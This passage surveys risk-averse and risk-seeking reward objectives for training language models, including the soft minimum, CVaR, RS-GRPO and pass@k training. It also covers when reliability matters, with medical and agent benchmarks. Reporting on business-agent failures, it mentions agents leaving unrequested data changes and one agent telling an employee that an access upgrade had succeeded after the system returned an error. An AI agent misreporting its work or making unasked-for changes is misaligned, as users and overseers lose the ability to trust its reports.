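Here too, the variance penalty applies to unusually high scores as well as low ones, so improving an answer can lower its reward. If the thorough answer's score for detail rose from 2 to 4, the mean minus the variance would fall from −1.75 to −4.75. The soft minimum never falls when a criterion's score rises.

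### Which criteria get the extra weight?

Standardised scores are relative to the group, so the soft minimum doesn't necessarily give more weight to the criteria a model finds hardest. If 15 of 16 answers pass a criterion, the one that fails scores about −3.9, which strongly affects the soft minimum. If only one of the 16 passes, each failure scores about −0.26 and has little effect.

A measurement by Montero and colleagues fits this. The criterion on which a three-billion-parameter model was consistently weakest received slightly more than an equal share of the weight under the soft minimum (1.009 times) and less than an equal share under the strict minimum (0.922 times).

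Standardising also cancels any priorities a developer builds into the scores. A criterion worth 0.3 points and one worth 1 point have the same standardised scores if the same answers pass both. The priorities only have an effect if the developer applies them after standardising.

### Results on medical questions

Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on medical prompts with 5 to 17 criteria each, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. They tested the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical questions with their own rubrics. The table gives the average score over five training runs, first at each run's best checkpoint and then after the final step.

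| How the criteria are combined | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.178 → 0.111 | 0.192 → 0.022 | 0.207 → 0.042 |
| Soft minimum | 0.180 → 0.154 | 0.214 → 0.152 | 0.254 → 0.217 |
| Lowest score | 0.180 → 0.136 | 0.190 → 0.041 | 0.243 → 0.157 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.172 → 0.023 | 0.215 → 0.160 | 0.222 → 0.153 |
| One overall mark from the judge | 0.167 → 0.072 | 0.196 → 0.160 | 0.242 → 0.143 |

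At 14B, the soft minimum scored 0.254 and the mean scored 0.207, a gap about three times its standard error. Montero and colleagues had earlier reported 0.261 and 0.215, so the repeated runs lowered both scores but left the gap almost unchanged. The soft minimum leads a single overall mark by only 0.012, which could be chance. Much of its apparent advantage comes from the mean performing poorly.

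The methods differ more at the end of training than at their best checkpoints. Every method got worse after its best checkpoint, and at 3B and 14B the soft minimum lost the least. The variance penalty was unreliable. It was slightly ahead of the soft minimum at 7B, but at 3B it ended at 0.023, far below the plain mean's 0.111. This may be partly because the penalty tends to punish improvement.

These scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used HealthBench both to pick each run's best checkpoint and to choose k. They chose a schedule that raises k from 0.5 to 2 because of a 7B run that finished at 0.204, but the schedule averaged 0.152 over five runs. A similar schedule, from 1 to 2, finished at 0.000 in its only run.

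In single runs at 7B, training with the soft minimum instead of the mean improved accuracy, completeness and awareness of context, but worsened communication quality and instruction following. Models trained with the mean were strong on communication, at 43.1% in the five 7B runs, and poor on completeness, at 12.3%. A user who needs a clear explanation more than a complete one might prefer a model trained with the mean.

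Restoring the rubric's priorities may help as much as penalising uneven scores. In one 7B run, the researchers applied the priority weights after standardising and then took the mean. That model finished at 0.213, compared with 0.026 for the mean without these weights and 0.204 for the soft minimum. Each method was run only once, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

With only two criteria, the soft minimum mainly helped models learn faster. In a task that involved calling software tools, models learned the required format sooner with the soft minimum than with the mean. Accuracy on a separate tool-calling test was 71.9% with both methods at 1.5B parameters, and at 3B it was 80.4% with the soft minimum and 80.7% with the mean.

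### What if one of the criteria is wrong?

A rule that puts extra weight on the lowest score may put it on a grading error. To test this, Montero and colleagues randomly reversed the judge's verdicts on the 3B model's weakest criterion. Reversing half of them made the verdicts on that criterion random. The strict minimum then gave the criterion 2.1 times an equal share of the weight, and the soft minimum gave it 1.2 times. Random verdicts give about half the answers a standardised score near −1, which is often their lowest score on any criterion.

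The corruption changed HealthBench scores by at most 0.008 with any method, too little to distinguish from chance. The soft minimum therefore seems to tolerate random errors in one criterion, at least at this scale. The test doesn't cover a judge that consistently rewards some feature of the text. A policy can learn to exploit that kind of error, unlike random ones.

### Can the overall score hide the same failure?

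The HealthBench score is a sum over criteria, so it can rise while answers get worse in an important respect. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum raised its HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered its score from 54.1 to 26.0 on doctors' separate criteria for whether an answer gets the key decision right for that user. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case.

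The researchers then sorted the same criteria into groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. Since each criterion is either met or not, this is the same as taking the lowest score in each group. The score on the doctors' criteria rose to 34.9, and to 36.8 when the researchers also rewrote each group as a single requirement stating what would void it. Both scores are far below the untrained model's 54.1.

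Putting all the criteria in one group gave a similar score, 36.9, but in about two-thirds of the sampled sets, every answer then received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them. A strict worst-case rule can therefore remove the differences in reward that training needs.

Asking the judge for one overall mark gave a score of 36.7, about as good as grouping. In Montero and colleagues' experiments, a single mark also came close to the soft minimum's best result at 14B. The benefit may therefore come largely from no longer scoring the criteria separately and adding them up, rather than from variance aversion itself. Montero and colleagues don't report a separate score on the doctors' criteria, so their results can't rule out a similar decline.

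### How far does the protection reach?

There is reasonably good evidence that training on the worst outcomes improves average performance on hard prompts, at least as measured by the scores used in training. There is much less evidence about rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers has only a 6% chance of appearing among the 64 answers that Liu and colleagues sampled for each prompt, and the safety of a deployed model may depend on failures that are far rarer.

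The largest model in any of these experiments has 14 billion parameters, and most are much smaller. Current leading models fail less often on simple requests, so a batch of ordinary prompts may contain few failures. Risk-averse training might then adjust the model based on harmless differences between good answers.

None of these experiments measured whether training on the worst outcomes makes a model's best stories, essays or ideas worse, so its effect on open-ended work is also unknown. At α = 0.5, CVaR gives policy B a value of 3 whether its successful attempts score 10 or 20, so training does not reward improvements to its best work. To measure the effect, researchers would need to sample many answers to each prompt from risk-averse and ordinary models at the same KL divergence, and have independent graders judge the best answers as well as the worst.

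## Does rewarding the best attempts restore variety?

Training can give extra credit to a model's best attempts instead of counting all attempts equally. Models trained this way usually solve more problems when allowed many attempts at each, mostly because hard problems count for more in training. But when rewards are pass or fail, this training doesn't directly reward a model for finding several correct answers to the same problem.

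### A risk-seeking version of GRPO

Jiang and colleagues built RS-GRPO on the entropic objective with κ above 0. It changes only the advantage formula. For an answer with reward r, the advantage is

A = (1/κ) [exp(κr) / M − 1],

where M is the average of exp(κr) over the group of answers. As κ approaches 0, A becomes the reward minus the group's average.

Suppose four answers score 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 1. Their ordinary advantages are −0.55, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, so training slightly reinforces the two middle answers. At κ = 4, the advantages are about −0.24, −0.11, −0.11 and 0.45, and training reinforces only the best answer.

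This can help a rare answer that is better than a common one. In the earlier example, where the common answer scores 0.8 and the rare one scores 1, probability times advantage was 0.162 for the common answer and 0.024 for the rare one. At κ = 8, the products are 0.013 and 0.030, so under exact updates the rare answer gains on the common one from the start.

Jiang and colleagues showed the effect on a bandit with 100 arms, each with a fixed reward. The rewards had one peak at 1.0 and a lower one at 0.6, and the starting policy put most of its probability on the lower peak. The policy stayed at 0.6 with average-reward training and with κ below 4. With κ of 4 or more, it reached 1.0.

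They also proved that an ordinary update can make the best action less likely, whereas an update with a large enough κ always makes it more likely. If κ is too large, learning slows down, because the formula divides by κ while the best action's advantage stops growing. The proof uses exact updates, which account for every action, including ones a language model might never sample.

### What changes when rewards are pass or fail?

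If a model solves a prompt with probability p and rewards are 1 or 0, the entropic objective for that prompt is

V(p) = (1/κ) log(1 + p(e^κ − 1)),

and its slope is

V′(p) = (e^κ − 1) / (κ [1 + p(e^κ − 1)]).

With these rewards, the RS-GRPO advantage is (1 − p)V′(p) for a correct answer and −pV′(p) for a wrong one. The ordinary GRPO advantages, without division by the standard deviation, are 1 − p and −p. Risk-seeking training multiplies both by V′(p), so it still favours the same answers to each prompt and changes only the prompt's weight.

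Training on pass@k has the same structure. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* that the gradient of pass@k for one prompt is the ordinary gradient multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1). The table compares the weights each objective gives to prompts with different success rates.

| Objective | p = 0 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
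| Average reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Entropic, κ = 2 | 3.19 | 1.23 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Entropic, κ = −2 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 1.23 | 3.19 |
| Pass@4 | 4 | 1.69 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Pass@8 | 8 | 1.07 | 0.06 | below 0.01 | 0 |

At κ = 2, a prompt that the model almost never solves gets about seven times the weight of one it almost always solves. Pass@8 is far more extreme and gives almost no weight to prompts that the model solves half the time. But as with GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a high weight doesn't help if none of the sampled answers is correct.

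The weights also explain why these objectives tend to preserve entropy. Entropy falls when the likely answers are correct, which is typical of prompts the model has nearly solved. The weights make these prompts count for less. In the earlier example with answers at 90% and 10%, one step changed entropy by about 0.020 in either direction. At κ = 2, entropy falls by only about 0.009 if the common answer is correct and rises by about 0.039 if the rare one is.

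### How well does RS-GRPO work?

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepMath, a large set of maths problems, and tested it on six benchmarks. RS-GRPO with κ = 2 averaged 28.6% on pass@1, compared with 26.6% for GRPO, and 48.3% on pass@32, compared with 45.3%. Five of the benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems, so the three-point gain in pass@32 is about one problem on each of those. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the gain in pass@32 was larger, from 37.5% to 42.0%, but pass@1 barely changed.

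To see where the gains came from, the researchers sampled 1,024 answers to each competition problem from the 7B models. For 8% of problems, accuracy was zero with GRPO and up to 40% with RS-GRPO, while the reverse was true for 3%. But answers to some easy problems became less reliable. For 3% of problems, accuracy was perfect with GRPO and between 60% and 100% with RS-GRPO, while the reverse was true for only 1%. This fits the weights in the table, because a prompt the model nearly always solves counts less than half as much as it does in plain average-reward training.

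RS-GRPO did not always restore the base model's ability to solve problems when given many attempts. With more than 256 attempts, GRPO did worse than the base model for three of the five models, while RS-GRPO did better than the base model. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RS-GRPO also did worse than the base model when given many attempts. The Llama model's pass@32 on MATH500, the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts, was 89.6% before training, 78.4% after GRPO and 83.8% after RS-GRPO. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the best policy was too far from the starting one for training to reach it.

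Ordinary training doesn't always cause such a loss, at least at moderate k. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), GRPO raised the pass@32 of a small Qwen3 base model from 62.7% to 69.4%.

### Training on pass@k directly

In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) sample n answers to a prompt and consider every subset of k answers. In the version they used for their experiments, an answer's advantage is how much it raises the best score in a subset, averaged over all subsets that contain it. This also works for graded rewards, such as the share of tests a program passes.

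The table shows the effect of training with k = 8 instead of k = 1, which is ordinary average-reward training. Walder and Karkhanis used the easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

| Model and task | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, maths | 22.2% → 20.7% | 42.6% → 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 51.2% → 48.6% | 56.8% → 61.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, coding | 37.7% → 35.8% | 61.0% → 71.9% |
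| Llama 3.1 8B, coding | 67.4% → 63.6% | 72.8% → 79.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0% → 26.7% | 8.2% → 44.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3% → 29.7% | 8.0% → 43.1% |

On maths and coding, the model is slightly worse for users who sample once but better for those who can check 16 answers. On ARC-AGI-1, both groups gain because average-reward training had stalled. In another run, Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1. This improved pass@k and kept pass@1 as high as ordinary training did.

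Small differences in these results should be read with some caution. With ordinary training, the Llama model's coding score rises by 0.07 points from pass@1 to pass@2, but by 1.8 points from pass@2 to pass@4. For a single model, the second attempt must add at least as much as either the third or the fourth, so the figures probably come from different checkpoints or samples.

In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) started with a simpler method. They divided the answers into groups of k, counted a group as correct if any answer in it was correct, and gave every answer its group's advantage. A wrong answer can therefore get credit for a correct one in the same group. To check whether this credit alone explained the improvement, they rewarded random wrong answers, and performance got worse. They then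 derived a formula for the average advantage over all possible groups, which removes the noise from the grouping.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on logic puzzles, reached a pass@1 of 12.9% after ordinary training, 17.9% after pass@k training, and 30.8% after pass@k training followed by ordinary training. The 32-billion-parameter version changed little, with scores of 45.2%, 44.5% and 46.8%. Cryptography puzzles account for much of the difference between the two models' gains. The small model solved 1.2% of them after ordinary training and 96.9% after both stages, while the large model already solved 95.8% after ordinary training. Pass@k training seems to help most when a model is able to learn a skill but ordinary training has failed to teach it.

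Jiang and colleagues compared RS-GRPO with both methods and with Mahdavi and colleagues' method, which multiplies the ordinary advantages by k(1 − p)^(k−1). The table gives average pass@1 and pass@32 after training on DeepMath.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.4% / 37.5% | 26.6% / 45.3% |
| Walder and Karkhanis | 16.7% / 36.6% | – |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | 20.4% / 42.3% | 26.2% / 51.0% |
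| Chen and colleagues | 20.9% / 41.2% | 26.3% / 49.8% |
| RS-GRPO | 21.3% / 42.0% | 28.6% / 48.3% |

At 7B, RS-GRPO scored highest with one attempt but not with 32. Its milder weights may explain both results. The pass@k methods, run with k = 4, stop learning from a prompt once more than 12 of its 16 answers are correct, whereas RS-GRPO keeps learning until all 16 are.

Walder and Karkhanis's method did much worse here than in their own experiments. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to its advantages never being negative, so training reinforces correct samples without penalizing wrong ones, and entropy collapses. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes an estimator for the same objective whose advantages average zero, which should make training more stable.

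### Why can pass@1 fall?

Since pass@1 and pass@k favour the same answers to each prompt, the trade-off between them must come from conflicts between prompts. Barakat and colleagues call this prompt interference. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that helps with one may harm another.

Suppose a model can choose between two approaches. One solves 60% of problems and the other solves the remaining 40%, but the model can't tell which kind of problem it is facing. Always using the first approach gives the highest pass@1, 60%, but pass@4 is also only 60%. Pass@4 is highest, at 94%, when the model uses the first approach about 53% of the time, but pass@1 then falls to 51%.

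Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on pass@8 in five runs. Pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The gradients of the two objectives were almost unrelated at the start and pointed in increasingly opposite directions as training went on, as the explanation predicts.

### Does the variety of good answers increase?

As the two-approach example shows, rewarding the best attempts can encourage variety, because the model benefits from trying different approaches when it can't predict which one will work. This incentive disappears once the model can solve the problem reliably. With pass or fail rewards, the entropic objective and pass@k depend only on the success rate p, so, like the average reward, they don't favour giving many different correct answers over repeating one.

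The published measures of variety don't show whether models find more kinds of correct answers. Jiang and colleagues counted distinct final answers to competition problems and found more after RS-GRPO than after GRPO. But these problems normally have only one correct final answer, so the extra answers must be wrong. Chen and colleagues measured variety only among wrong answers. Both results suggest that the models explore more, which may help them find a solution, but neither is evidence that someone who asks for 16 stories would get more good ones.

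### When only the best answer matters

In scientific discovery, a single excellent solution can be worth more than many good ones. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) continued to train an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on one problem at a time. They sampled 512 solutions in each of 50 training steps, often starting new attempts from promising earlier ones. The user keeps only the best solution, so the model's average performance doesn't matter.

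They used the entropic objective and adjusted κ during training. A very large κ makes early training unstable, but a small one has little effect later, when the remaining improvements are tiny. If two solutions score 1.00 and 1.01, κ = 2 gives the better one only 2% more weight before centring. Giving it twice the weight of the other would require a κ of about 69.

The table shows results for one task, writing a fast program for a graphics processor. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

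| Training | Reuses earlier solutions | Best runtime (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, adjusted κ | Yes | 1,203 |
| Entropic, κ = 2 | Yes | 1,484 |
| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| Entropic, adjusted κ | No | 5,274 |
| None | No | 5,352 |

Average-reward training was barely better than no training. The entropic objective produced a much faster program, but only when combined with the reuse of earlier solutions. The comparison covers one task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that more tuning could have improved the alternatives. They also applied the full method to other fields, including mathematics, where it lowered the best known upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem from 0.380924 to 0.380876.

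### A risk-averse method that explores more

*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calls its objective risk-averse but reports more exploration and higher pass@k than with GRPO. The method draws five questions at random, samples ten answers to each, and groups the answers into ten bundles, each with one answer to every question. It scores each bundle by its number of correct answers.

The objective leaves out the best fifth of bundle scores, gives the middle three-fifths normal weight and gives the worst fifth 1.5 times that weight. All the answers in a bundle share one advantage. If the cut-offs for the worst and best fifths are scores of 2 and 3, bundles with 0, 1 and 2 correct answers get advantages of −4, −2.5 and −1, and bundles with more get 0. An extra correct answer therefore raises the advantage most in the lowest-scoring bundles.

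With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, pass@1 averaged 46.7% on six hard maths benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for *DAPO* and 40.4% for GRPO. On easier maths, the lead over *DAPO* was only half a point. Entropy stayed much higher than with GRPO, and the lead over GRPO was larger at 8 and 16 attempts than at one. When Ren and colleagues reversed the objective to emphasise the best bundles, entropy fell sharply, and accuracy on MATH reached 54% instead of 56%.

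In their explanation, the covariance between an answer's log-probability and its advantage determines whether entropy falls. They assume that a model is unusually confident in its best-scoring and worst-scoring answers. Leaving out the best scores removes some reinforcement of confident successes, and putting extra weight on the worst scores discourages confident mistakes. Both effects lower the covariance, so entropy falls more slowly.

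The proof covers answers to one prompt when their rewards are smoothly distributed, not bundles with whole-number scores. The supporting measurements compare different questions. They show that the model is confident on very easy and very hard questions, but not whether the same pattern holds among the answers to a single question.

### Can seeking and avoiding risk have the same effect?

RS-GRPO seeks risk across the answers to one prompt, while *RiskPO* avoids low scores across a set of prompts. The formula for V(p) shows how the two can be compatible. The explanation below is derived from the published formulas, not from experiments.

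At κ = 2, the slope of V(p) falls from 3.19 to 0.43 as p rises, so each further gain on a prompt adds less to V. Suppose one model solves two prompts 90% and 10% of the time, and another solves both half of the time. Their average rewards are equal, but V averages about 0.60 for the first model and 0.72 for the second. Seeking risk within each prompt therefore means avoiding uneven success across prompts, and both favour progress on hard prompts.

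Risk aversion within a prompt does the opposite. At κ = −2, the slope rises from 0.43 to 3.19, so training concentrates on prompts that the model has nearly solved. The average values become about 0.40 for the uneven model and 0.28 for the even one.

This reconciliation fits the stated aim of *RiskPO* better than its use of random bundles. A correct answer's expected weight depends on how likely the other four answers in its bundle are to be correct. With the cut-offs above, the weight is about 1.38 if the model solves each of the other questions 20% of the time, and about 0.19 if it solves each of them 80% of the time. But when bundles are drawn at random, hard and easy questions are grouped with the same mix of other questions on average, so a correct answer to either has the same expected weight.

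The distribution of bundle scores then depends only on the model's average accuracy, so raising accuracy on a hard question from 10% to 20% has the same effect on the scores as raising it on an easy one from 80% to 90%. Before clipping, the expected update is therefore the ordinary average-reward update multiplied by the same factor for every question. GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, gives very hard questions more weight than this update does.

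So the gains probably have another cause. When every answer to a question is wrong, GRPO learns nothing from that question, but *RiskPO* can still give the answers negative advantages and push the model towards other answers. Its published formula never produces a positive advantage, and Jin and colleagues found that entropy stayed high when they left out tokens with positive advantages. *RiskPO* also clips whole answers instead of single tokens. The reversed objective is some evidence that the emphasis on bad bundles matters, but reversing the objective also changed the sizes of the advantages.

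Researchers could test the reconciliation by bundling questions of similar difficulty. Hard questions would then be grouped together and get a larger weight, as the risk-averse objective is meant to ensure. If entropy and pass@k improved more than with random bundles, the emphasis on hard questions would be a likely cause.

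## When is predictability worth a lower average?

A predictable answer is worth a lower average score when failures do serious harm that nobody notices in time and the user gets only one answer. A bolder answer is usually better when failures are harmless, or when a reliable check can pick out the successes. In most of the cases below, the predictable answer is better because the score leaves out some of the harm, so the bolder answer is worth less on average despite scoring higher.

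### A break-even example

Suppose a steady answer is always worth 6 to the user. A bold answer is worth 10 if it succeeds and −L if it fails. With a success rate of p, the bold answer is worth 10p − L(1 − p) on average, which is more than 6 when p is above

(6 + L) / (10 + L).

| Situation | Success rate the bold answer needs |
|---|---|
| One answer, L = 0 | 60% |
| One answer, L = 10 | 80% |
| One answer, L = 90 | 96% |
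| One answer, L = 90, but the user catches nine failures in ten | 79% |
| Best of four answers, perfect check, L = 0 | 20.5% |
| Best of four answers, perfect check, L = 90 | 55% |

In the fourth row, failures that the user catches are worth 0, so the average loss per failure falls from 90 to 9. In the fifth, at least one of the four answers has to succeed 60% of the time. If each answer succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)⁴, which reaches 0.6 at p = 0.205. The last row assumes that the user must act on one of the answers even if all four fail. If the user can reject all four, the required success rate is 20.5%, as in the fifth row. If the user can fall back on the steady answer, any success rate above zero is a gain, ignoring the resources that the extra attempts use.

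The figures for four answers assume that the attempts succeed or fail independently. If a model gives the same answer four times, the extra attempts add nothing, and the bold answer again needs a 60% chance of success. Losing variety therefore does the most harm when answers can be checked.

The check also has to be more reliable when failures are more harmful. Suppose it accepts every success and a fraction f of the failures. An accepted answer is then good with probability p / (p + f(1 − p)). At L = 90 and p = 50%, this reaches the required 96% only if f is below about 4%. Sampling more answers raises the chance that at least one passes, but an accepted answer is no more likely to be good.

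In practice L is hard to estimate. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the failures of AI agents as heavy-tailed, meaning that most are benign and a few are catastrophic. Suppose 99 failures in 100 cause no loss and the other one causes a loss of 9,000. The average loss is 90, so the bold answer needs a success rate of 96%. A developer who examined 100 failures would have a 37% chance of seeing only harmless ones, and might then conclude that a 60% success rate was enough.

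### Medical advice

Someone who asks a model about a symptom usually reads one answer and often can't tell whether it is wrong. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical questions, therefore includes a worst-of-k score, the expected lowest score among k answers to the same question. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the reason is that one wrong answer in healthcare can outweigh dozens of correct ones. OpenAI's o3 averaged 0.60 on the benchmark, nearly twice GPT-4o's 0.32. Worst-case performance on HealthBench is a third lower, according to the literature survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025).

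Other models' scores fell further on a different test. In *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025), each model answered 60 clinical cases ten times. The worst-of-ten score was about a third below the single-answer score for MedGPT, a specialised medical model, and two-thirds below it for Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may be steadier.

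Each patient sees only one answer, but if ten patients ask the same question, one of them gets the worst of the ten. Worst-of-k scores also include grader noise. If ten equally good answers receive marks with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest mark will be about 0.15 below the average, even though no patient received worse advice.

Counting harmful answers separately can reveal differences that an average hides. In *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 67.1% and GPT-5.4 averaged 66.8%. But 27.0% of Claude's answers contained unsafe advice or a dangerous omission, compared with 47.5% of GPT-5.4's. Because omissions count as harm, a vaguer answer isn't necessarily safer if it leaves out a warning sign.

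### Unattended software agents

No one checks the work of an unsupervised agent before it issues a refund or changes a booking. Researchers often measure the reliability of such agents by the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, written pass^k. When each attempt scores either 1 or 0, pass^k is the same as the worst-of-k score.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an early result from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks. GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts and in all eight attempts 25% of the time. If it had been 61% likely to succeed on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only 2% of the time. So its success rates differed widely between tasks, and it must have been very reliable on some of them. *PhysicianBench* (2026), where agents work with patient records, shows the same pattern for a newer model. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 46.3% of single attempts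 and in all three attempts on 28.0% of tasks, compared with the 10% expected if its success rate had been equal across tasks.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. A program compared the final state of the databases with the correct state, so an attempt failed if the model left out a change or made an extra one.

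| Model | Average success | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra is far more consistent than GPT-5.4, but its average is seven points lower. A company that had one agent attempt each task once would do better with GPT-5.4. This is true for any L, as long as both models' failures are equally harmful, because GPT-5.4 fails less often.

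Consistency is useful when the company can choose which tasks to give the agent. At L = 90, a task is worth handing over only if the agent succeeds at least 96% of the time, which in 20 attempts means every time. GPT-6 Astra did so on 231 tasks and GPT-5.4 on 128. But 20 attempts are too few to establish a 96% success rate. An agent with a true success rate of 90% would pass all 20 about 12% of the time, and it takes 74 successes in a row to rule out a rate below 96% with 95% confidence.

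Kimi-K3 is the best of the four if one success in 20 attempts is enough. But relying on one success requires a check that recognises the right outcome and a way to undo the failed attempts, and a business may have neither. In records from 12 models, 81% of failed attempts ended cleanly after the agent had called a tool that changes data, so they looked finished. At least 43% left behind a change nobody had asked for. In one case, the system returned an error when the agent tried to upgrade an employee's access, but the agent told the employee that it had gone through.

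*CHI-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on healthcare workflows, treats success in all three attempts at a task (pass^3) as the meaningful measure, on the grounds that every case must succeed. That is a good reason not to count the best of three attempts, but it doesn't justify preferring pass^3 to the average success rate. If the agent handles each case once, the expected number of failures depends only on that average. Pass^k, which requires success in all k attempts, is the right measure when the same task recurs and a single failure spoils the whole series.

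Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's chance of success on a task. A task scores 0 if the agent succeeds half of the time, and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, so the measure means little without the success rate. An agent that always solves 60% of tasks and never solves the rest gets a consistency of 1, while one that has a 60% chance on every task gets 0.04. The first agent's failures are much easier to plan around because they always fall on the same tasks.

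They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of research tasks for general assistants. A combined reliability score, which includes consistency, robustness to small changes and the accuracy of the model's stated confidence, improved far less than the success rate. The reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to attempt a task. The study covers only two benchmarks, with five attempts per task, but like the results of Li and colleagues, its results show that a higher success rate doesn't guarantee steadier behaviour.

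How much reliability an agent needs depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. Such an agent may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an unattended system. Likewise, under the break-even formula, a 90% success rate is too low at L = 90 but more than enough if a reviewer catches nine in ten failures.

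### Mathematics and creative work

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid, so a failed attempt wastes only computing time. A model that proves a theorem on 1% of independent attempts has a 99.3% chance of proving it at least once in 500. With the example's values and the steady answer as a fallback, another attempt is worth making as long as the computing time it uses is worth less than 4p, or 0.04 at this success rate. There is almost no reason for caution here. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match what the mathematician meant, because the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

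Creative work also favours boldness when a person chooses from several drafts, because a bad story idea is easy to recognise and harmless to discard. Reading drafts does take time. If reading each one subtracts 0.5 from the payoff, the success rate that the bold option needs with four drafts rises from 20.5% to about 29%. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a brainstorming tool that always returned the same ideas would be highly consistent but poorly suited to its purpose. The case for boldness does not carry over to a condolence letter or an advertisement that a company sends automatically, because there is only one draft and nobody to reject it.

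### Is an average enough if it counts harm correctly?

Every threshold in the break-even example comes from maximising an average. If the reward gives a dangerous failure its true value of −90, risk-neutral training already favours the steady answer whenever that answer has the higher average. Adding risk aversion would then make the model too cautious. Suppose L = 10 and the bold answer succeeds 85% of the time. The bold answer is worth 7 on average but 4 under CVaR at α = 0.5, so risk-averse training would favour the steady answer, which is worth one point less on average.

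This argument is sound, but it depends on a reward that measures harm correctly. A reward model trained on comparisons may not do so, because comparisons don't record how strongly raters feel. Suppose raters prefer a successful bold answer to the steady one 75% of the time. They prefer the steady answer to a harmless failure 95% of the time, and to a dangerous failure 99.9% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the harmless failure scores 2.9 below the steady answer and the dangerous one 6.9 below it. The true gaps are 6 and 96, so a sixteenfold difference in harm becomes little more than a twofold difference in reward.

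The table shows the success rate at which each objective starts to prefer the bold answer.

| Harm of a failure | Correct value | Average learned reward | CVaR of learned reward, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0 | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| L = 90 | 96% | 86% | 93% |

The average learned reward penalizes harmless failures too much and dangerous ones too little. Using conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead removes most of the error on dangerous failures but makes the error on harmless ones worse. Risk aversion is therefore a crude correction that makes sense where most failures are dangerous. The percentages are invented, and how much real reward models understate differences in harm would have to be measured for each model.

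Even if the reward is correct, GRPO can cancel the difference between a score of 0 and one of −90, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. A failure that happens once in 100,000 answers would also be missing from most training batches, even if each contained 8,000 answers. Risk aversion doesn't help with failures that never appear in training, or with those that the reward model scores as successes.

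Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their combined score because averaging would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. An average hides such an agent only if the severity scale is too narrow. Their scale counts the most severe violation four times as much as the mildest. If it counted 10,000 times as much, the most severe violations would dominate the average. Nobody knows the right multiple, but a separate limit on serious violations avoids having to choose one. Where developers can estimate the harm, correcting the reward is better than making the objective risk-averse.

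### Consistency as a value in itself

Inconsistency can itself be harmful. Suppose an airline's agent approves 60% of refund requests that are identical in every relevant respect. Two customers with the same claim will get different decisions 48% of the time. A reward that scores each decision separately can't measure this unfairness, because detecting it requires comparing the two decisions.

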